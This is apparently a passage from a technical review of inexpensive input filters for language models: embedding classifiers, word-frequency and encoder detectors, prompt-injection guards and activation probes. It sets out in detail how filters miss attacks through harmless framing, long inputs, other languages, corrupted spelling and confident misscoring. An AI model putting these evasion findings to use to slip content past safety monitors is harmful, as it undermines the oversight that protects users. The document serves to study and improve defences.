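When a harmful request is a small part of an otherwise ordinary message, the rest of the message pulls the embedding toward acceptable texts. In a simplified model, each harmful token has the vector (1, 0), each harmless token has (0, 1), and the embedding is their average. An entirely harmful message then has a cosine similarity of 1 with a stored harmful example. If only a fifth of the tokens are harmful, the average is (0.2, 0.8) and the similarity falls to 0.24, even though the message still contains the full request. Real token vectors depend on context, so real embeddings don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but harmless text still lowers the similarity.

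Ahmed and colleagues tested their best classifier on 60 harmful prompts with harmless framing. At the default threshold of 0.25, it detected none of them. Their average score was 0.05, well below the threshold.

The paper proposes lowering the threshold to 0.03 for these framed prompts, and reports that this catches all 60 with no false alarms among 2,000 acceptable prompts. Its other figures contradict this. Most of the framed prompts reportedly scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. No acceptable prompt reportedly scored above 0.027, but the reported precision of 95.2% at the much higher threshold of 0.25 implies about 124 false alarms. All the reported scores are consistent with the default threshold missing every framed prompt, but the lower threshold needs to be tested again.

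### Long and mixed texts

Length makes dilution worse. The clearest measurements come from document search, where a short passage can decide whether a long document is the right result. In *Lost in a Single Vector*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid a short fact in documents of different lengths and checked whether a search for the fact put the right document first. They compared embedding each document whole with splitting it into chunks, embedding the chunks separately and averaging the results. Up to 4,000 tokens, the best of their four models did about as well either way. At 32,000 tokens, it succeeded 8% of the time with whole documents and more than 64% of the time with chunks. The same model produced both results, so its ability to take in long texts was not the main limit.

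A text's length affects embedding similarity less than changes of subject within it. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) compares texts that grow by repeating the same sentences with texts that grow by adding different ones. The embeddings of the varied texts are much closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart. A customer's long complaint about one bill may therefore be easier to classify than a shorter message that moves from a bill to a recipe to a request for code.

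It makes sense for a filter to score each chunk separately and act on the highest score, so that harmless chunks can't offset a harmful one. Long messages then have more chances of a false alarm, as do long conversations that are checked repeatedly. Very small chunks also lose context. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, chunks of 128 tokens gave a lower average score than whole documents, and chunks of 1,024 gave the highest. Some filters truncate long inputs instead. Chua and colleagues cut their bi-encoder's input to about 1,000 tokens, so later text doesn't affect the verdict.

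Mixed texts can also be short. Rzepka and colleagues measured how often their filters refused 336 off-purpose questions that also contained a few random export-control terms. They compared the centroid with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin.

| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
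|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (Japanese and English) | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| BERT (Japanese) | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| Multilingual E5-large | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |
| BGE-M3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| BGE-multilingual-Gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |

With four of the five embedding models, the trained SVM classifier refused more of the off-purpose questions than the centroid did at every number of added terms. The paper's conclusion that the centroid is more robust therefore holds on these questions for only one model.

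Even the perfect score needs caution, because a filter that refused everything would also score 100%, and the study reports no rate of wrongly refused on-topic questions. Rzepka and colleagues suggest that the acceptable questions form a tight cluster in the Gemma2 model, so that any added text, even on the right subject, moves a message away from it. If so, a genuine question with some background detail might also move away from the cluster.

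### Other languages

Multilingual embedding models are trained to place a sentence and its translation close together, so a filter built from examples in one language could work in others. Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 off-purpose questions into English and tested them on filters built only from Japanese examples. The centroid filters refused 79% to 100% of the questions, and the SVM filters refused 97% to 100%. With BGE-M3, which supports more than 100 languages, the centroid filter refused only 82%.

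The BERT model in the study is for Japanese only, and it refused all 34 English questions, probably because any English text looks unlike the Japanese examples. It might also refuse an English speaker's real question about export controls. The test included no on-topic questions in English, so it can't show whether the filter handles English or refuses all of it.

The *Reflex-Guard* test has a similar gap. It includes 800 harmful prompts in Bengali (315 originals plus paraphrases) but no acceptable ones, and the version of BGE-small it uses is an English model. A classifier that flagged everything in Bengali script would gain recall on this test without raising any false alarms. An operator with users in several languages therefore needs acceptable and unacceptable examples in each language.

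### Thresholds that do not carry over

What a cosine of 0.8 means depends on the embedding model. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 with one model and 0.19 with another.

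The models ranked the pairs about equally well, so their scores differ mainly in scale. Training crowds the vectors into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts get a high cosine, whereas vectors spread evenly in all directions would give them one close to 0. How high the cosine is depends on how the developers trained the model. In Cao's tests, models of the E5 family gave pairs with little in common a cosine between 0.6 and 1. With one of these models, the railway assistant's threshold of 0.3 would probably reject nothing. The scale also varies between models when they compare program code. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) equates a cosine of 0.71 from BGE-small with about 0.92 from E5-small.

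A team that upgrades its embedding model and keeps the old threshold can thus end up with a filter that blocks almost nothing or refuses nearly everyone, without any error message. Tacheny addresses this without changing the model, by fitting an increasing curve that converts each model's cosines to the scale of human ratings. With a threshold of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73% across the six models before the conversion and from 79% to 86% after it. An increasing curve never changes the order of two scores, so the conversion can't improve ROC-AUC. A reversed instruction that scores above a paraphrase before the conversion still does afterward. The converted values also shifted on data that people had rated under different instructions, so a filter needs examples from its own application.

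### What training on top can repair

A trained classifier largely removes the problem of scale because it learns the boundary for one particular embedding model. It needs retraining whenever that model changes, because its weights were fitted to the old model's values.

Learned weights can recover information that cosine similarity underweights. Cao left the embedding models unchanged and used examples of paraphrases and negations to learn a weight for each value in the embedding. With 500 training examples, average accuracy on the harder negation test rose from 59% to 75%, so the unchanged embeddings must already have contained information about negation. Doubling the number of examples added almost nothing. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds the same in models that match images with captions. Adding "not" shifts the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity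 score doesn't use this shift. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains the embedding model itself, using contrasting sentences written by a language model.

Such repairs may not work on new data. The weights that Cao learned from simple negations raised accuracy on the harder test by only about two points. Frias trained a classifier on cosine similarity and word overlap, and its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the data used to build it but 0.53 on separately written texts. The relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. A similar method could probably fix the confusion of topic with intent if the training data contained plenty of acceptable questions on dangerous subjects, but none of these studies tests that directly.

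A classifier trained on embeddings can't recover information that the embeddings lack. The clearest example is text beyond the embedding model's length limit. A passage in a long message may also have little effect on the message's single vector, which calls for splitting the message into chunks or using a detector that processes every token. Unusual forms of text can cause the same problem. Ahmed and colleagues report 7% recall on harmful prompts in an encoded form, and 100% after a preprocessing step converted them back to plain text, with the embedding model unchanged.

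Chua and colleagues suggest running a fast embedding check and sending uncertain cases to a cross-encoder. This is sensible for off-purpose inputs, because most of them are on clearly different subjects and the unclear ones tend to score near the threshold. But harmful requests with harmless framing scored about 0.05 in the *Reflex-Guard* test, so a rule like GuardChain's, which escalates scores from 0.35 to 0.65, would allow them without a second check. A low harm score from an embedding layer is therefore not enough to allow a message where missing a harmful one would have serious consequences.

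## What do small trained classifiers learn, and when are they confidently wrong?

The embedding classifiers described above learn only a set of weights to apply to embeddings from a pretrained general-purpose model. A small classifier can learn more of the task from labeled examples of acceptable and unacceptable inputs. It can be as accurate as a model many times its size on inputs that resemble those examples. It often fails on unfamiliar inputs, and its confidence score may be high even when it is wrong. It learns whatever wording best separates the two groups of training examples, which may have little to do with harm.

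### Word-frequency classifiers

The simplest text classifiers count terms and mostly ignore word order. They usually weight each term by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

TF-IDF(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the term t occurs in message d, N is the number of training messages, and df(t) is the number of training messages that contain t. Very common words hardly matter under this formula. If 990 of 1,000 training messages contain "the" and 50 contain "override", each "the" in a new message counts for ln(1,000/990), or about 0.01, and each "override" counts for ln(1,000/50), or about 3.

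A term can be a word, a pair of neighboring words or a short run of characters. In the study that introduced GuardChain, Majhi and colleagues used about 15,000 words and word pairs in one version and about 5,000 runs of three to five characters in another. They also gave their classifiers eight simple measurements, such as the message's length and its share of capital letters.

A linear SVM multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. A term therefore pushes the score in the same direction wherever it occurs, though a pair such as "kill process" can have its own weight. LightGBM uses boosted decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, and each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can learn that "ignore" matters mainly when "instructions" is also present, which a sum of single-word weights can't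 express.

Neither method accounts for synonyms. A word that never occurred in training has no weight, so it adds nothing to the score. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight of 3.5 for "malware", −0.4 for "how" and −0.3 for "make", plus a constant of −1.5, and uses the logistic formula from the previous section to convert the total to a probability. If each word counts once, "how to make malware" totals 1.3, for a probability of 0.79. If "ransomware" never appeared in training, "how to make ransomware" totals −2.2, for a probability of 0.10. The classifier therefore rates the second request as probably acceptable rather than uncertain, because the only words with any weight are harmless ones.

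### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a neural network that, like the embedding models above, computes a vector for each token based on the surrounding text. Input filters often use an encoder called DeBERTa, usually in a version with 184 million parameters. Its developers trained it on large amounts of ordinary text. To make a filter, a team adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the network, adjusting its weights so that its output matches the labels as closely as possible.

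Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the final layer, so the network can learn to keep distinctions that a general-purpose embedding underweights. An encoder can represent synonyms, negation and word order, so it could in principle distinguish an instruction to ignore earlier instructions from a question about why a chatbot ignored them. Whether it learns to do this depends on the training examples, because it could instead learn a simpler rule such as "flag anything containing *ignore*".

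Majhi and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa and Gemma-2B, a general language model with about two billion parameters. For both they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also trained Mamba-130M, a network with 129 million parameters that processes text in order while updating a running summary of it.

### Where the labels come from

Teams usually combine public collections and keep the labels that come with them instead of reading and labeling every training example. Everything in a collection of attacks therefore counts as malicious. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares 17 such collections, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only acceptable ones. A classifier can then get a high score by recognizing which collection a prompt came from. For example, if all the emails in the training data are acceptable, the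 classifier can learn to treat the layout of an email as evidence that a prompt is acceptable.

Other examples come from language models. *CAPTURE* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to write acceptable prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Labels can also be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model with 0.8 billion parameters, reports that an English test set systematically labels acceptable prompts as harmful. Correctly allowing those prompts raises a guard's measured miss rate.

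### The GuardChain comparison

Majhi and colleagues combined nine public sources of jailbreak prompts and acceptable ones. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.) After removing duplicates, they had 43,523 prompts, 55% of them malicious. They ran three tests:

- Familiar sources: they shuffled all nine sources together, trained on 70% of the prompts and tested on 5,924 others.
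- Held-out sources: they trained on four sources and tested on the other five.
- Corrupted spelling: they altered the prompts of the first test with look-alike characters, typing errors and invisible characters.

The table gives F1 scores. The last row shows the scores of a filter that flags every prompt, which depend only on the share of malicious prompts in each test.

| Classifier | Familiar sources | Held-out sources | Corrupted spelling |
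|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 |
| SVM, characters | 0.959 | 0.388 | 0.933 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 0.939 |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
| Flag everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 |

On sources seen in training, counting words works almost as well as a language model with two billion parameters. LightGBM missed 131 of 3,168 malicious prompts and wrongly flagged 68 of 2,756 acceptable ones, a false positive rate of 2.5%. The task is partly a matter of vocabulary, since a simple classifier that Majhi and colleagues limited to the 100 most informative terms still had an F1 of 0.896 on these sources. On held-out sources, the same kind of classifier scored 0.392 with 500 terms and only 0.303 with 20,000, so the extra terms described the training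 sources better without helping to recognize new attacks.

All the word-frequency models scored below 0.43 on held-out sources. The drop reflects both new vocabulary and a partly different task. Much of the full collection consists of prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules or play a role, while the held-out sources include AdvBench, which contains plainly worded requests for things like malware. The pattern rules discussed earlier also missed such requests, and a classifier that has learned the phrasing of jailbreaks is unlikely to flag them.

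F1 is a poor guide on the held-out test, which has only 100 acceptable prompts, all from a single source. Recall is more informative, and it was 27% for the word SVM, 48% for DeBERTa and 67% for Gemma-2B. The higher recall came with more false alarms. The published figures imply that Gemma-2B flagged about 20 of the 100 acceptable prompts, while LightGBM, with pattern rules in front of it, flagged three. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so even LightGBM's result is little help in predicting false alarms in live use.

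Mamba's high score on held-out sources calls for caution because it flagged roughly 40 acceptable prompts and may have been trained on those sources. The paper reports results for one trained version of Mamba on all three tests. If its jailbreak training data came from all nine sources, as the familiar-source test requires, that data included the "held-out" sources. The paper attributes Mamba's score to a grasp of attack intent, but earlier exposure to these sources could also explain it.

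The corrupted-spelling results seem to reverse the ranking. LightGBM scores 0.948, while Gemma-2B scores 0.687, slightly below a filter that flags everything. Character runs help a little here, because altering one letter changes only the runs that contain it. But elsewhere the paper reports an F1 of about 0.35 for LightGBM on the same test. The higher figure probably comes from a version trained on corrupted text, and the lower one from a version trained on clean text. If Gemma-2B was trained only on clean text, the comparison mostly measures the benefit of training on corrupted text and doesn't establish that word counts handle corrupted spelling better than a language model does.

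### Why a confident error is worse than an uncertain one

GuardChain escalates inputs that LightGBM scores between 0.35 and 0.65, so the next layer can still catch an attack scored at 0.40 but never checks one scored at 0.05. A classifier that makes many uncertain errors costs more to run because it escalates a lot, but confident errors limit how many attacks the whole cascade can catch. If the first layer confidently allows 60% of attacks, the cascade can't catch more than 40% of them, however good its later layers are.

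Majhi and colleagues call this failure confident miscalibration. They report that 72.2% of the held-out attacks (2,307 of 3,196) received confident benign scores. But that count includes every attack that the rules and LightGBM missed, and the cascade escalated and caught 397 of these because their scores were in the uncertain range. LightGBM can therefore have been confidently wrong on at most 1,910 attacks, or 60%. Even at 60%, most attacks from unfamiliar sources would never have triggered a second check.

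Corrupted spelling had a similar effect on the LightGBM version that scored about 0.35. Only 11% of the corrupted prompts received scores from 0.35 to 0.65, although the classifier misclassified far more of them.

Larger models have this problem too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) finds that language models trained to judge safety tend to be overconfident and that their calibration is significantly poor on adversarial inputs. This is awkward for a cascade, where a reliable measure of uncertainty matters most on attacks.

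### Recognizing the collection instead of the attack

Fomin measured how much standard tests overstate classifier performance. He left out each of the 17 collections in turn, trained classifiers on the rest, and tested them on the one left out. For classifiers based on Llama-3.1-8B, ROC-AUC was 0.996 with the usual method, which draws training and test prompts from the same collections, and 0.912 with whole collections left out. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. These classifiers were probes, which take a model's internal activations as input, but the cause lies in the data, so text classifiers have the same problem. Another classifier, trained to identify which collection a prompt came from, was right up to 96.6% of the time.

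An overall average can hide large differences between datasets. When Fomin left HarmBench out of training, the classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B caught 43% of the benchmark's harmful requests. When he left out InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool responses, the same method caught 99%.

He also ran two published DeBERTa detectors on his data, and they failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of acceptable prompts, but it caught just 8% of injections hidden in outside material and none of the harmful requests. The detector from deepset caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of acceptable ones. Both were built to detect prompt injection, which partly explains why ProtectAI's missed the plain harmful requests. An operator who expected a "malicious prompt" detector to catch both injections and harmful requests would still be poorly protected.

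### False alarms on trigger words

The same kind of shortcut produces false alarms. *InjecGuard* (2024) uses the term "over-defense" for a detector's tendency to flag acceptable sentences that contain words common in injection attacks. Its main example is the word "ignore". ProtectAI's detector gives that word so much attention that it flags a harmless instruction containing it, and so does the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that this version of Prompt Guard also classified "hello!" as an injection.

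Part of the trouble with Prompt Guard was the meaning of its labels. It had separate outputs for "injection" and "jailbreak", and its developers told the PromptShield team that "jailbreak" was closer to what most people mean by prompt injection. When Majhi and colleagues counted either label as unsafe, the detector flagged 95% of acceptable prompts from familiar sources. An operator who uses the wrong output can therefore make a usable detector perform badly, in tests or in use.

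*InjecGuard* introduced NotInject, a test made entirely of acceptable prompts that each contain one, two or three trigger words, so any flag is a false alarm. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports NotInject results for several language models trained as guards. The false positive rate of IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5%, and its average confidence in its wrong verdicts on the three-word prompts was 78%. In a cascade like GuardChain, an acceptable message with a score that high would normally be above the range for escalation, so the filter would block it without a second check. Each group has only 113 prompts, so Granite's increase was from two false alarms to twelve.

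These results show an association between trigger words and false alarms, but prompts with more trigger words may differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of the words, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, inserted a word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", into an acceptable prompt and an unrelated technical term of similar length into a copy. The trigger word raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while the unrelated term did not raise them.

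If a surface feature of a prompt, such as a certain word or a position in the text, predicts the label much better than intent does in the training data, a model can reduce its training error by relying on that feature alone. In many attack collections, the injected instruction comes last. To test whether models learn this pattern, Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama-3 trained to resist injection refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% before that training. These tests used the protected language models themselves, fine-tuned to refuse attacks, so the effects may differ in size for separate filters. Separate filters are still likely to learn the same shortcuts, because their training method and much of their data are similar.

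### False alarms without any trigger word

Testing detectors only on trigger words would miss some of the worst false alarms. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the tool outputs they would screen in an AI agent, a system in which a language model calls tools such as an email search or a banking service. The detector checks each output for injected instructions before the model receives it.

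Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls from two agent test suites, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any attack, so that the outputs were certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks and ran the same calls again. For five of the detectors, the table gives the false positive rate at the default threshold and the recall when the threshold is adjusted to flag 1% of acceptable inputs in the same test. BIPIA is an older set of attacks inserted into emails, tables and programming answers.

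| Detector | False positives, ordinary text | False positives, AgentDojo | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

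PIGuard came out of the InjecGuard work, and Liu found that the two detectors return identical scores. PIGuard's developers set out to reduce over-defense, but it gave a score of 1.00 to a password tool's output that contained only a notice that the password had been updated. One false alarm can stop an agent's whole task, and a task often involves several outputs, so PIGuard's false alarms on 29.5% of AgentDojo outputs would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

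The structure of the text seems to cause many of these errors. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of excerpts from ordinary software documentation, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the tables, badges and other markup. On AgentDojo outputs, removing the field names cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and left its recall almost unchanged. Cleaning the input adds almost no overhead, so it is worth trying, but it didn't make PIGuard useful on this material, because recall at a 1% false positive rate was still only 3.0%.

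PIGuard reached 95.1% recall on BIPIA because its training data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. None of the test attacks were among them, but the surrounding emails, tables and code answers were of the same kind. The training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack texts, but as short prompts. When Liu placed the InjecAgent attacks inside τ-bench outputs, having trained on an attack's text didn't help PIGuard detect it. It caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those with an attack it hadn't.

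Liu's recall figures are somewhat inflated, because he set each threshold on the acceptable inputs he also used for testing, and none of the attackers adapted to the detector. Both agent suites are also simulations with tidy, machine-readable outputs. The false positive rates are more dependable, because detectors with many false alarms on one suite tended to have many on the other.

### Other languages and long inputs

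A word-frequency classifier trained only on English has no features for most words in other languages. It would give a harmful message in Thai almost the same score as an empty message, and that score may well be a confident "acceptable". Majhi and colleagues tested only English. An encoder pre-trained on many languages has a better starting point, but *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) notes that most guard models are not fine-tuned on multilingual data, partly because many languages have few labeled examples.

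The usual response is to translate English examples. *CREST* (2025) describes sorting 100 languages into groups of similar ones, picking one or two well-resourced languages from each, and translating the training data into those 13. The researchers then fine-tune XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, and rely on it to apply what it learns to the other 87. HaloGuard's smallest model, also trained on translations, scored 86.1 out of 100 on PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test that is itself translated from English. The test measures whether a guard can handle the language more than whether it can handle the slang, euphemisms and local subjects that appear when people write in it. Few tests are written in the target language from the start. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) points out that even in LinguaSafe, which covers 12 languages, only a fraction of the prompts were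 originally written in the language being tested.

Classifiers also miss harmful text in long inputs because they don't always receive all of it. The detectors in Liu's study accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, and most cut off the rest. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a guard called AgentDoG had a higher limit of 15,360 tokens, but it had to judge coding agents' records, which are very long. Its software cut the middle out of 17.3% of one agent's records and 42.2% of another's. Its accuracy was close to chance. The researchers think the missing text contributed to this, though they don't claim it was the only cause.

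Both versions of Prompt Guard instead split long inputs into segments, as suggested earlier for embeddings, but this doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested detectors with several segment sizes and found that no detector had both few misses and few false alarms at any of them. Message length is easy to measure, so a cascade can escalate every input that exceeds a classifier's limit, whatever its score.

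### What the remedies have achieved

Training on hard negatives is the most direct way to reduce over-defense. *CAPTURE* added acceptable prompts containing trigger words, written by GPT-4o, to the training data of DeBERTa detectors, with a separate detector for each of three subjects. PIGuard's results suggest that this approach has limits, because its developers concentrated on trigger words and the detector still failed on tool outputs that contained none. Hard negatives need to resemble the acceptable inputs that the filter will receive, including ordinary ones.

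Prompt Guard's false positive rate on AgentDojo outputs fell from 31.9% in its first version to 0.6% in its second, and its recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 9.5% to 69.4%. On BIPIA, however, its recall fell from 36.0% to 10.4%. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent suites, was trained on five public collections of instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched those collections for the attacks in his tests and found no exact copies. This is good evidence that training on inputs of the right form helps, even when the attacks are new.

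The effect of adding more sources is less clear. When Majhi and colleagues trained on a mix of all nine sources, F1 on the five previously held-out sources rose from 0.795 to 0.997 for Gemma-2B, from 0.645 to 0.969 for DeBERTa, and apparently from 0.412 to 0.991 for LightGBM. So the choice of training data mattered far more than the choice of model. But the mixed training set was a random 70% of the same corpus and probably contained many of the test prompts. Even LightGBM can learn these sources once it has examples of them, but these results don't establish that a classifier trained on all nine would work well on a new source.

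Training a network on new data can make it worse at tasks it learned earlier. Majhi and colleagues first trained Mamba on hate speech, personal information and toxic comments, then on jailbreaks. The second round raised its F1 on jailbreaks from 0.03 to 0.96 but cut its F1 on toxic comments from 0.63 to 0.30. A team that retrains a filter after a new attack should also rerun its old tests.

Fomin tried to remove the influence of individual collections with seven standard techniques, such as giving some examples more weight and deleting the directions in the data that best identified a collection. They changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the 8.4-point gap he was trying to close. Deleting the identifying directions made the results worse, apparently because some of them also carried information about attacks.

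Recalibration adjusts a detector's scores to match observed frequencies. Majhi and colleagues recalibrated their SVMs with isotonic regression, which uses labeled examples to fit a curve that converts each raw score to the share of examples near that score that were malicious. The SVMs still caught only 23% to 27% of attacks from held-out sources. The curve can be accurate only for data like the examples used to fit it, and like the conversion of cosine scores described earlier, it can't reverse the order in which the detector ranks two messages. Recalibration is still useful on familiar traffic. LightGBM's best threshold was 0.33 for jailbreaks and 0.15 for toxic comments, so an escalation range centered on 0.5 can miss the messages whose classification is actually uncertain.

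A cascade could instead escalate inputs that seem unfamiliar, even when the classifier's score is confident. For a word-frequency classifier, one sign of unfamiliarity is the share of terms that never occurred in training. Majhi and colleagues suggest using this to widen the escalation range for corrupted text, but they haven't tested it.

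## Can the protected model's own activations serve as the cheap layer?

Every detector described so far processes a message separately, and the protected model then processes the same text again. A probe avoids this duplication by using the protected model's activations, numbers that the model already computes while processing the message. A probe therefore adds very little computation, and the best probes are nearly as accurate as a prompted language model. But a simple probe fails almost completely on very long inputs, and only someone who runs the model can use a probe.

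### From activations to a score

A language model is a stack of processing steps, also called layers, which are unrelated to the layers of a cascade. Each model layer updates every token's vector to reflect the token's context. These vectors are called activations, and each has several thousand values. A single value rarely corresponds to a recognizable concept, so a probe has to combine many of them.

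A linear probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages over the tokens:

s = b + (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation vector of token j at a chosen model layer, n is the number of tokens, w is the probe's weight vector and b is a constant. The logistic formula then converts s to a probability. This is the same calculation as logistic regression on an embedding, except that the vectors come from the protected model instead of a separate one. To train the probe, a team runs labeled messages through the model, saves the activations, and fits w and b without changing the model's own weights.

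Probes can also be small neural networks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes with 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the model whose activations they read. They had an F1 of 0.99 on one collection of harmful and harmless prompts, but only 0.83 and 0.84 on two others.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

Cunningham and colleagues, whose newest system at Anthropic has a linear probe as its first layer, compare the computation a probe needs with what a separate classifier needs. Their example probe reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. With 46 model layers and 4,096 values per layer, that makes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A classifier built on the smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about two operations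 for each of its four billion parameters, or 8 billion per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

The exact ratio depends on the model's dimensions, and the example seems to use the wrong number of values per layer. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) gives this number as 5,376. The probe would then need about 495,000 operations per token, still 16,000 times fewer than the separate classifier. A probe on a single layer needs only about 11,000 operations per token.

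Operation counts leave out the work of moving data, but measurements on a running server also show that probes slow it only slightly. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, ran 1,000 probes at once alongside a language model, and the server kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. In their system, a separate network first converts the activations into features that people can often describe in words. Unlike most probes, each probe is a short logical rule over about four of these features, so an operator can read the whole rule, as with a keyword list. But the probes' accuracy averaged 80.5% over 24 classification tasks, which is too low for blocking messages.

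### Access and timing

Only developers who serve their own models and people who host open-weight models can run a probe. A company that buys access to a model through an API can't, because it receives only text.

A probe also can't run until the model has processed the message, whereas a keyword rule or a small text classifier can reject a message before the model does any work. The probe can still stop the model before it starts to reply, which saves the cost of generating the reply. In a cascade, a probe therefore saves money mainly by reducing how often a more expensive detector has to run.

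A probe also depends on a particular version of the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) contrasts probes with text-based filters, which work the same way whichever model they protect. Updating the model can change what its activations represent, so the team has to test the probe again and may have to retrain it, much as a new embedding model requires a new classifier.

### Google DeepMind's test on cyber misuse

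The most detailed public study of probes as input filters is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind published in January 2026. The researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are hard to filter because they closely resemble requests from people defending their systems, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

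They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples and kept some kinds of input out of training to test how well the probes generalized to them. The table shows which kinds they used at each stage and how heavily they weighted errors on each kind.

| Inputs | Training | Setting the threshold | Test | Error weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, short | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Ordinary traffic, long | No | No | Yes | 50 |
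| Hard negatives, short | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Hard negatives, several turns | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Attacks, short | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Attacks, several turns | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Attacks, long | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes | 5 |

The hard negatives are acceptable security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The researchers made the long inputs by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. The ordinary long inputs average more than 900,000 tokens, the length of several novels.

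The test data differed from the training data even when the kind of input was the same. The ordinary traffic came from one Google product in training and from another in testing. The researchers set the thresholds on prompts unrelated to programming, then tested on programming prompts. This makes the study more informative than one that randomly splits a single dataset into training and test sets.

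To compare detectors with one number, the researchers used a weighted average of the error rates:

error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the false positive rate or miss rate on one kind of input, and wᵢ is its weight. A one-percentage-point rise in false positives on ordinary traffic counts as much as a ten-point rise in misses on one kind of attack. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are very rare. They tolerate more false positives on hard negatives, which make up little of the traffic.

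### How averaging hides a short passage

Suppose a linear probe gives each token of a harmful 50-token passage a score of 6 and every other token a score of −2, and a message's score is the average over its tokens. A 100-token message containing the passage scores 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. A 100,000-token message containing it scores (50 × 6 − 99,950 × 2) / 100,000, or −1.996, which gives a probability of 0.12, the same to two decimal places as for a message with no harmful passage. Embeddings of long texts dilute short passages in the same way.

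In the DeepMind tests, the linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.13% of the long attacks. An attention probe missed 87.88%. It computes a weighted average, with learned weights meant to favor the important tokens, but even small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens add up.

The remedy is to average over a short stretch of text and keep the highest result. The probe that the researchers selected for further tests first passes each activation vector through a small neural network, which produces a value vⱼ and an importance aⱼ for each token. It then computes a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the largest:

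score = maxₜ (Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

In the example above, the score would be 6 at either length if all tokens were equally important. This rolling-window probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long inputs.

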